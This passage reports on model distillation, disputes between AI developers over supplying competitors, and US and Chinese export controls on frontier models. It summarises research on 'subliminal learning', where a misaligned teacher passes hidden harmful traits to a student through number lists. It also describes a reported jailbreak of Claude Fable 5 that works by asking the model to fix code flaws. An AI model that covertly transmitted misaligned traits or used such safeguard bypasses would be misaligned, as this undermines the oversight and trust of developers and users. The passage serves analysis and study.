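A student can also pick up traits that nobody can see in the training text. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues demonstrated this in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, had it continue lists of random-looking numbers, and kept only the responses that were purely lists of numbers. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

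More harmful traits spread in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher on insecure computer code, which made it give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. They again collected only numbers and removed ones with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of a set of open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none.

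The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A Qwen model trained on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pick up that model's preferences. The main exception was between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and the researchers learned that these two had started from the same initial weights.

A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical weights, and fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights by a small amount a. On a given input, the teacher's outputs change by about Ja, where J records how strongly each output depends on each weight. The student then takes one small training step to reduce the squared error between its outputs and the teacher's. This changes its weights by b = ηJᵀJa, where η is the learning rate and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The dot product a·b equals η|Ja|², which cannot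 be negative. So whatever the input is about, the step never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, and it usually moves them closer. A student that starts with different weights has a different J, so the result no longer holds. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version for a single small step. Real fine-tuning takes many steps on sampled text, so the proof explains the experiments but doesn't guarantee the same outcome in every case.

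Claude and the Chinese models that allegedly learned from it came from separate pretraining runs. On this evidence, Claude's hidden traits would mostly not have passed to them, but its visible habits could have, including any mistakes or biases in the collected answers. Harvesting outputs should therefore spread fewer hidden faults between rivals than copying weights, although the experiments used simple traits and cannot rule out other ways for such faults to spread.

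The risk is higher among models with a common ancestor, such as those built on Kimi K2.5. If a company fine-tuned its own version of K2.5 on answers from another version, a hidden trait could pass to the company's version even if the company had read and approved every line of the training data. A state that stole an American model and used it to write training data for new versions of that model would face the same problem.

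## Developers that refuse to supply competitors

Most companies that want an advanced model can pay for access to one, as Hubinger expected. The exceptions are companies that compete with the supplier and companies whose owners are in countries the supplier avoids. An acquisition can also turn a customer into a competitor, as happened when SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026.

### OpenAI's dispute with Cursor

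Cursor lets programmers choose among models from several developers, and OpenAI had supplied it for nearly four years. In April 2026 Cursor agreed to train its own models on SpaceX's computers. It said then that a shortage of computing power was holding its systems back, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026). The agreement gave SpaceX the option to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion break-up fee, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports. SpaceX wanted a coding tool to compete with products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Fortune (2026).

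SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's contract and proposed to shut off access to its models on 12 November. The contract let OpenAI cancel only within a limited time after a change of ownership, and the 76 days' notice was the longest it allowed. In the meantime, Cursor would get no new models, including the upcoming Astra. That may have been the more serious loss, because Cursor's customers expect the latest models.

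OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It did not say that it refused to supply competitors. It gave two examples from Elon Musk's other companies. The first was that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it. This was apparently the data licence that the New York Times described in 2023, under which OpenAI paid Twitter about $2 million a year until Musk ended it because he thought the price too low. The second was that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, his AI company, had violated OpenAI's terms. According to PC-Tablet's *OpenAI Cuts Model Access for Coding App Cursor Following SpaceX Acquisition*, Musk had acknowledged that xAI used outputs from OpenAI's systems to help train its Grok models. OpenAI added that Astra's abilities gave it a new responsibility to make sure customers followed its terms.

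Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI executive, said the company's withdrawal from Cursor "boils down to trust." Competition probably mattered too. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, argued that the decision made access to models a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex. The two motives are hard to separate, because training on a supplier's outputs breaks its terms only when the resulting model competes with the supplier's own.

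Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that the companies were trying to resolve the matter. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less".

As alternatives, Cursor offered models from Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, as well as Composer, its own model built on Moonshot's weights. Anthropic said it would add computing capacity for Claude users in Cursor. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 was already available in Cursor. Musk had described it as comparable to Anthropic's Opus models but faster and cheaper, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

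Even with the cut-off, users could still have used OpenAI's models in the tool by connecting their own OpenAI accounts or by going through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. The answers would still have appeared in software that SpaceX controlled, so the cut-off would have done little to stop someone from collecting them for training.

OpenAI dropped its plan to cut off Cursor. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, received the entire GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement strengthened protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both companies had made it possible. Neither company published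 the protections or the price.

Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats two guesses from the news site TechCrunch about why OpenAI changed its mind. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and SpaceX may have wanted OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. Nothing confirms either guess. OpenAI got stricter terms after threatening to leave, and Cursor never lost the models it already had.

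### Three refusals by Anthropic

Anthropic acted faster against Windsurf, another coding tool. In spring 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Windsurf failed to get direct access to Claude 4 when it came out in May. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had cut nearly all of the company's direct access to its Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice.

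Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for customers it expected to work with for a long time. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google then hired Windsurf's leaders, and another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained of the company. Windsurf regained full access to Claude after that, so Anthropic had evidently objected to OpenAI as the expected owner.

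A few weeks later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself. WIRED reported on 1 August 2025 that OpenAI had lost access to Claude's programming interface earlier that week, and did not mention any advance notice. OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, which it called a direct violation of its terms. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard practice and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's interface.

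Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. Later that month, the two companies published results from testing each other's models for dangerous behaviour. A developer can therefore let a competitor test its system but not use it for other work.

Before September 2025, Anthropic excluded users in China and some other countries, but Chinese companies could buy access through subsidiaries elsewhere. That month, Anthropic also excluded any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries, wherever the organisation operated. For example, a Singapore company would be excluded if a Beijing company owned 60% of it through a holding company in a third country.

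Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. It also said they could use Claude to support the armed forces, or distil it to develop competing models. The rule took effect immediately, although ByteDance's coding tool Trae, which served foreign customers from Singapore, kept offering Claude until November. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Giving up that revenue is some evidence that the company was serious about the rule. Anthropic later said, however, that Chinese developers still reached Claude through resellers and false accounts.

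### Contracts and licences

OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic's standard commercial terms go further and forbid customers to use its service to build any competing product or service, including by training competing models. Google has a similar rule. OpenAI accuses xAI of using OpenAI models' output to develop competing models, and says xAI's own terms contain a similar ban.

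These rules are broad enough to give the supplier a good deal of choice in how to apply them. Cursor trains Composer, which competes directly with Claude for programmers' work, yet Anthropic calls Cursor a trusted partner. Cursor may not be breaking any rule, since large customers often have their own contracts that change the standard terms. But a small company under the standard terms cannot easily tell how similar its product can become to the supplier's before the supplier objects.

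A breach of the rule is hard to prove because a programmer who asks for help with a bug and a developer who collects training examples may send the same request. A supplier can look for suspicious patterns, as Anthropic does, but it cannot see how the customer uses the answers. A clause that lets the supplier cancel after a change of ownership avoids this problem, because the supplier has to show only that the customer has a new owner. OpenAI used such a clause against Cursor.

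Location limits are easier to apply, but customers can easily avoid them by going through someone else. In June 2024 OpenAI gave developers in China and other unsupported places about two weeks' notice that it would block their traffic. Microsoft, which had its own right to sell OpenAI's models, said its eligible customers in China could continue to use them through its cloud service.

Developers that publish weights put their limits in licences instead. Since Llama 2 in 2023, Meta has required a company to ask for permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Meta may refuse for any reason. The rule applies to a handful of very large companies, and a company that passes the threshold later needs no permission for that version. Meta also used to forbid companies from using Llama's outputs to improve other language models. Since Llama 3.1 in July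 2024, it has allowed this if the name of any resulting model they publish begins with "Llama".

Llama 4's 2025 licence withheld rights from companies based in the European Union, though not from people using products that contain the model. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 restricts larger businesses that sell access to language models. Meta was mainly keeping its model from the largest technology companies, while Moonshot was protecting its income against competition from other hosts. Either developer would have to sue to enforce its terms.

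### When selling to a competitor pays

A developer earns money by selling to competitors, but they may use its model to take its other customers. Suppose a competitor pays a developer $100 million a year for its model, and the developer keeps $40 million after paying for computation. With the model, the competitor wins customers who would otherwise have brought the developer $60 million a year in profit. Supplying the competitor therefore appears to cost the developer $20 million a year.

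That comparison leaves out what the competitor would do after being refused. If it could switch to another supplier's model and still win two-thirds of those customers, refusal would protect only $20 million of the developer's profit and give up the $40 million profit from selling to the competitor. The developer would do better to keep selling, because refusal is profitable only when it protects more profit than it gives up. When computing power is scarce, however, refusal gives up almost nothing, because the developer can sell the same capacity to someone else. According to Kaplan, Anthropic was in this situation in June 2025.

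The Cursor dispute fits this reasoning fairly well. Cursor relied on OpenAI for only a small part of its traffic and had strong models from other suppliers, so a refusal could have done Cursor little damage. OpenAI would also have lost a popular place to sell Astra.

Hubinger had a different situation in mind, in which one developer reaches advanced AI first. If that developer refused a competitor access, the competitor would have no equally good supplier. Refusal would then protect far more of the leader's profit, although the competitor might also be willing to pay far more. Several developers had models of similar ability in 2025 and 2026, so the cases from those years may understate how often a clear leader would refuse.

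Direct competitors supply one another on a large scale. Amazon and Google develop their own models and also sell Anthropic's Claude through their cloud services. Both have invested in Anthropic, so they gain when it does well. Microsoft began offering Claude in its Copilot products in September 2025, though it was OpenAI's largest backer. In 2026 OpenAI ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and put its own models on Amazon's Bedrock service, according to Distill Intelligence's *AI Leaders Weekly Briefing*.

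Some of these arrangements put the weights themselves on a competitor's computers. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, Amazon copies each supplier's model into accounts that its staff operate and the supplier cannot enter. Microsoft, which named OpenAI as a competitor in its 2024 annual report, has rights to OpenAI's models, including their weights, until 2032 under terms the two companies announced in October 2025. By the time of that announcement, Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI and paid in $11.6 billion of it. A developer will evidently give its weights to a competitor if the competitor brings enough money, computing power or customers, and if the developer trusts a contract to limit what the competitor does with them.

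Competitors also rent chips to each other. Reflection, an American start-up that develops open models, agreed to pay SpaceXAI $150 million a month from July 2026 until the end of 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). The full term would cost $6.3 billion, but either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month.

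Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf because of an expected sale to OpenAI, but promised Cursor, another coding tool, more capacity after it was sold to SpaceX. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, but Anthropic may have treated Cursor differently because it depends on SpaceX's data centres and cutting Cursor off could have put that supply at risk.

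## Two states restrict foreign access to their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI chose which competitors to refuse, but in 2026 the American and Chinese governments both moved to make some of these decisions themselves. In June the United States ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using its two newest models, then withdrew the order 18 days later. In October China proposed requiring developers to get a licence to send the country's largest models abroad, although foreigners could still use them over the internet.

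### An earlier American rule on weights

The United States had already tried to control the export of weights. In January 2025, during President Biden's last days in office, the Commerce Department issued a rule best known for limiting exports of AI chips. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from 18 allied and partner countries. Training the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take about an eighth of that number of operations.

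The department exempted published weights because a licence cannot stop the spread of a file that anyone can download. It also exempted unpublished models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since a rival could download the better one. Foreigners could keep using even the most powerful models through hosted access.

The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. It objected that the rule burdened American companies and had damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners. Its order to Anthropic 13 months later covered only two models but made no exception for allies.

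### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was available to the general public, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and went to a smaller group of customers.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that this included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers that day but kept its other models available.

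The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export-control powers against a particular frontier model, and reported in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a US official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Under this *deemed export* rule, an order about exports could apply to foreign staff in Anthropic's own offices.

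The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without issuing a public rule. It did so in 2022, when it told Nvidia to get a licence before selling its most advanced chips to China. The directive to Anthropic looks similar, although the company's statement refers only to "national security authorities" and does not name a statute.

Using this power to restrict hosted access was a larger step than using it to restrict chips, because a foreign user of Fable 5 receives only the model's answers and not a product like Nvidia's chips. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that renting out computing power over the internet was not in itself an export, because the provider did not send the customer any software or technology. The June order was too brief to settle how far the department can go in treating a model's answers differently from rented computing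 power.

### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying. A supplier can usually tell which country a request comes from and who pays for the account, but not the user's nationality. Requests from a French engineer in Chicago look much like those from her American colleagues. Many people also use Claude through their employer's software, so Anthropic may not know which employee made a request.

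Greenberg Traurig warned Anthropic's customers that they might have the same difficulty. A company could break the rules if a foreign employee used a tool that passed requests to Fable 5, or if an automated program sent them on the employee's behalf. Some software switches to the latest model automatically, so a company might not know it was using Fable 5. The firm advised companies to find every tool that could reach the two models and block or redirect it.

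To exclude individual foreigners, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship from everyone who used the models, including its business customers' staff. Its existing restrictions on Chinese-owned companies are much easier to apply, because it can check who owns a business before opening an account.

### The suspected bypass

Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak* (a way to get round a model's refusals) that affected Fable 5. Officials described it to Anthropic only verbally. It apparently consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws.

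Requests to find software flaws are hard for a safeguard to handle because a programmer who wants to fix a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it both need to find it first. Refusing all such requests makes a model much less useful to the people who protect software, but accepting them gives some help to attackers.

Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the technique that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Before the launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None had found a *universal jailbreak*, which would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities.

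Anthropic suspected that no developer could currently prevent every bypass of its safeguards, and that someone would eventually find a universal one. It therefore tried to make bypasses either narrow or hard to find, and kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could detect and study attacks. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow bypass, frontier developers would essentially have to stop releasing models.

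Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law setting out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

This account comes from a company defending its main product, and the government may have had information it did not share. Even so, a ban on foreigners is a poor remedy for a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the same technique. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, foreigners could also have found the same flaws with a model they were still allowed to use. The government's best answer would be that foreign intelligence services are among the most capable attackers, and that export law let it act within days.

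The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city agency 深圳市商务发展促进中心, lists this as a revocation of the order. A revocation would mean that Anthropic did not need a separate licence for each foreign customer. The US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so its concern apparently extended beyond Anthropic's safeguards.

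### The position of allies and foreign customers

Anthropic described the order as applying to all foreign nationals, regardless of their country's relations with the United States. British officials whose institute had helped test Fable 5 fell under the same ban as users in Beijing. The 2025 rule on weights, by contrast, had treated close allies differently.

Large foreign companies could also lose access. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, has agreed with Anthropic to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees across 56 countries, and an order of this kind could cut nearly all of them off from Anthropic's newest models in a single evening. In June such customers could switch to older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, but Greenberg Traurig pointed out that switching might require a company to check its contracts, its rules on data and whether the older model did the job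 properly.

The risk is greater for a government. A ministry that builds a public service on an American model depends on the supplier and on officials in Washington, who may act without warning or explanation. The June order would not have affected a ministry that had downloaded a weaker open-weight model. Although the interruption was short, it gave allies a practical argument for sovereign AI, such as South Korea's programme to build a model at home.

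The order also hurt American companies, because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. Similar orders would harm the United States too, which may discourage the government from issuing them. If suppliers start checking every user's nationality, however, a later order could cut off foreigners without affecting Americans, and the government would have less reason to hesitate.

### China's draft catalogue

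Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. It added algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports. On 16 October 2026, the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed 40 more entries, 23 of which concern AI. The ministries would ban exports of six of those 23 and require licences for the other 17.

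The entry that matters most for copying covers the core technology of large models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would qualify if it met any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations, on measures such as overall performance, volume of use, safety or training efficiency.

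The first figure matches the threshold in the American rule of January 2025. No published Chinese model was thought to have reached it by 20 October. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Kimi K2's pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ by the 6ND formula, counting only the 32 billion parameters it uses for each token.

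The second condition is much easier for mixture-of-experts models to meet. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, well over the limit, but uses only 104 billion for each token. Moonshot would have to train it on about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as it used for K2, to reach 10²⁶ operations. ChinaTalk lists K3 and three models from Baidu and Alibaba as the only Chinese models above two trillion parameters. Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion. A developer could deliberately stay just below the limit.

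The top-ten condition is vague because the ministries did not choose a ranking organisation, and different organisations often disagree. A fairly weak model might qualify because many people use it. Developers would also struggle to apply the condition before a release, since outsiders usually need access to a model before they can rank it. The condition is most practical for models that a company first offers as a hosted service and later considers sending abroad.

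Developers would need a licence to export these models' weights, important checkpoints (weights saved during training), source code and architecture designs. They would also need one for their methods for training models efficiently and running them faster. China's proposal therefore goes further than the American rule of 2025, which covered the weights but not the training methods. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, warns that companies could need a licence to pass on one of these methods even if they kept the model itself in China.

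Other entries depend on the training data. Companies could not export a model trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and would usually need a licence to export one trained on "important data", which roughly means data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The licence requirement would not apply if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer met conditions such as preventing the model from reproducing it. For a model trained on as much text as Kimi K2, 0.1% would be 15.5 billion tokens.

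Accounts of the draft differ on how these data rules relate to the capability thresholds. The Straits Times describes a restriction on models that were trained on important data and also have two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. The Beijing lawyers and ChinaTalk treat the data rules and the thresholds as separate, so a model could need a licence under either. This reading would cover many more models.

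### China's reasons

The commerce ministry said it wanted to keep AI safe and controllable. It gave the example of programs that write malicious code and change it to avoid detection, which criminals or hostile groups could use against power networks, defence systems or government computers. The draft would ban exports of some of these programs outright.

This explains the ban on malicious software better than it explains the limit on parameters. A model's size is a poor guide to whether it is designed for hacking, and the ministry would let foreigners keep using the largest models online. ChinaTalk thinks the entries on frontier models and chip design are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. It also points out that China has used the catalogue to protect industries where other countries depend on China, such as rare earths and battery materials.

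Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told The Straits Times that the proposal was more than routine maintenance. He saw it as a sign that China would keep defending industries where it has a growing advantage, even while relations with the West are calmer. The ministry denied that the proposal targeted any particular country.

The draft also covers obtaining a system by buying the company that made it. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company founded in China that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities reviewed the sale and forced its reversal. Under the new procedure, a Chinese developer must register before a foreign company takes control of any listed technology, and would need an export licence once the catalogue is final.

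### Is publishing the weights an export?

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba have spread their models mainly by publishing the weights, so the catalogue's effect depends heavily on how it treats open release. The ministry addressed this in a Q&A, which the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reproduced in full in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The Q&A listed releasing AI technology as open source among the kinds of "technology export" that would get automatic licences or similar help. Publishing the weights of a model above the thresholds would therefore count as an export, but the developer could normally go ahead as soon as it had filed the paperwork.

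The ministry made a separate exception for technology that is already public through open release or academic papers, which the catalogue would not cover at all. Kimi K3's weights were public before October, so people who have them can keep copying them. The exception would not cover an unpublished K4, and Moonshot would have to file before releasing K4 if the model met one of the conditions.

The table shows how the ministry proposes to treat a restricted model, depending on what its developer does.

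| What the developer does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an API, website or app | No export licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | No export licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence available |
| Gives unpublished weights to a foreign customer | Licence required |

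The main uncertainty is how automatic the licences will be. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice (reported in Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). He also thought the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships in which foreign cloud companies host the most capable Chinese models.

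Even if officials always granted the licence, the government would learn of a major release before it happened and could object. At present the developer chooses whether and when to publish. Under the proposal, it would choose knowing that officials could refuse or take a long time to reply.

The lightweight exception is also uncertain. A company could shrink a large model by storing its weights in fewer bits, or distil it into a smaller one, and ship the result on a phone or laptop. The Beijing lawyers note that the ministry has not said how different such a version must be from the original. They advise companies not to assume that calling a model "on-device" will qualify it for the exception.

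### After the consultation

The public had until 15 November to comment. In early December, two law firms still described the new entries as proposals. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, says the ministries had yet to decide the final scope. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which followed two days later, does not report a final catalogue either.

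One part took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the 40 technologies with the commerce ministry, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no earlier case in which China had combined proposed additions with an interim registration system. ChinaTalk suggests that the ministry wants to learn what companies export before it settles the rules.

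The first results were mild. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. This is the government's own publicity, but it supports the view that officials expect developers to register before they publish weights. ChinaTalk's list of models above two trillion parameters includes none from either company, so they may have registered because of the top-ten condition or to be safe.

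Lawyers were less sure about what else companies had to report. More than a month after the announcement, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) said it was still unsettled which technologies and activities require registration. The exception for public technology gives developers a reason to publish large models before the final catalogue takes effect.

### What a foreign state could still copy

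The American order stopped foreigners from using two models, but it did not change their access to the weights, which Anthropic had never published. A foreign state that wanted its own copy of Fable 5 would have had to steal the weights on 13 June, just as it would have on 11 June.

The order interrupted distillation. If US agencies were right that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the company had only three days in June to collect answers before the shutdown and then had to wait until Anthropic restored access. The order did not remove answers Moonshot had already stored or prevent it from questioning other American models. Nothing indicates that the government issued the order to stop distillation, although Anthropic had complained to two senators about Alibaba two days earlier.

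China's proposal would have almost the opposite effect. A foreign ministry could still use the largest Chinese models online and save the answers to train its own model. But it might no longer be able to get the weights or the unpublished parts of the training recipe, which would make it harder to run a Chinese model on its own computers or repeat the training run. If officials grant the automatic licences as promised, this loss would be small, because developers could continue to publish.

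What each government restricted also reflects what its companies offer. The best American models are available only as hosted services, so the quickest way to keep foreigners from using one is to shut off the service. Chinese developers give away their weights, so their government cannot control who uses a model unless it acts before publication. The ministry's proposal would put conditions on publishing weights, which let foreign users run a model without depending on a Chinese supplier, but would leave hosted services open to them.

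China has also promised to ease exports of technology that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body it backs, need for joint projects and training. The American rule of January 2025 similarly favoured allies. If such preferences become common, a country's choice of AI system could depend on its alliances as well as on price and quality.

A state that fears losing access to Chinese models can protect itself cheaply by saving the published weights now, even if it does not plan to run them soon. The files for Kimi K3 fit on one ordinary hard disk.

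## The United States bars DeepSeek from government systems

On 19 October 2026, three days after China proposed limits on exporting its largest models, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order requiring civilian agencies to stop buying from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and remove its products from their computer systems. The US government was refusing a system it could have had for free, since DeepSeek gives away its model weights.

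### What the order covers

Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, had signed the order on 24 July. He acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which set up a council to judge whether a supplier endangers national security. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the council makes a recommendation, and the Department of Homeland Security then decides whether to act on it for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies.

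US defence, intelligence and homeland security authorities have all issued orders excluding DeepSeek. According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), the defence and intelligence orders appear in a government procurement database without explanation. The Department of Homeland Security's order gives reasons and covers more products.

The order applies to departments such as the Treasury, State and Justice, except for their national security systems. Agencies must drop DeepSeek and its affiliates from their approved product lists and online marketplaces. They must also remove any DeepSeek products they already have, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek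 Off Government Systems* (2026) points out that the purchasing ban does not mention these third-party products. Read literally, the order would allow an agency to buy one but then require the agency to remove it immediately.

Government contractors have less freedom to interpret the ban because many of their contracts contain a standard clause that requires them to look for excluded products, including any that a subcontractor supplied. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) says they must report anything they find within three business days. Companies and individuals who do no government work can keep using DeepSeek.

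Agencies had 60 days from the order to ask for an exception. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public learned of the order. DHS must review the order within a year and every year after that.

The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, had begun blocking DeepSeek much earlier, on 28 January 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. That was eight days after the company released R1. The Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from government devices. In December 2025, Congress restricted its use in intelligence systems.

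The early Pentagon block targeted DeepSeek's own service. Bloomberg reported at the time that Defense Department staff could still use a DeepSeek model through Ask Sage, an approved American platform that did not connect to Chinese servers. The 2026 order for civilian agencies does not distinguish between DeepSeek's own service and its models hosted on other platforms.

### Which products are built on DeepSeek?

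Perplexity's R1 1776 is plainly a third-party product developed from a DeepSeek model. A version of Microsoft's Copilot Cowork that ran on DeepSeek V4, which Microsoft was evaluating in June, would be one too. Other cases are harder to classify. Tamindir's *DeepSeek, ABD Devlet Kurumlarında Yasaklandı* (2026), a Turkish account, cites the technology site The Register, which could not tell whether the phrase means software that sends requests to a DeepSeek model or any program written with a DeepSeek model's help. If it means the second, an agency would have to know whether its suppliers' programmers had used a DeepSeek model.

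Distillation raises a similar problem. DeepSeek made its smaller R1 models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. They are DeepSeek products, although Alibaba pretrained Qwen and Meta pretrained Llama. If an American company trained its own model on R1's answers, it would be using DeepSeek's outputs but none of its weights, and it is unclear from the wording whether that model is covered.

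An agency may also use DeepSeek unknowingly through a gateway such as OpenRouter. In ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam said the requirements would need to be clear and technically enforceable.

CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that the order names no other Chinese developer. The order therefore does not cover Cursor's Composer 2, which is built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot is subject to the same Chinese laws as DeepSeek, so if those laws justify excluding DeepSeek's hosted service, they also justify excluding Moonshot's.

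### The published reasons and evidence

DHS first pointed to the location of DeepSeek's servers in China, where the law gives government cyber and intelligence agencies broad power to enter private companies' systems. DeepSeek collects personal information from people who open an account and may track their devices. Officials and contractors might also type sensitive material into its apps. DHS warned that China could combine this material with public data to produce "actionable intelligence" about Americans or government programmes.

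The evidence for these concerns is public and fairly strong. The order cites DeepSeek's privacy policy, which states that the company stores users' data in China, and an analysis of its iPhone app by the security company NowSecure. In February 2025 NowSecure found that the app sent some data without encryption and protected other data with an outdated cipher whose key was written into the program.

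DHS then claimed that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", citing the flaws found in the iPhone app. Those flaws are poor evidence of anything hidden in the weights, because the app is ordinary software that sends questions to a model, and an agency that downloads the weights doesn't need to install it. The accounts of the order give no example of malware in a DeepSeek model.

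MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* says DHS also warned of inaccurate, biased or harmful answers, which other accounts do not mention. DHS did not cite the September advisory that accused DeepSeek of distilling American models, so it did not present the ban as a punishment for copying.

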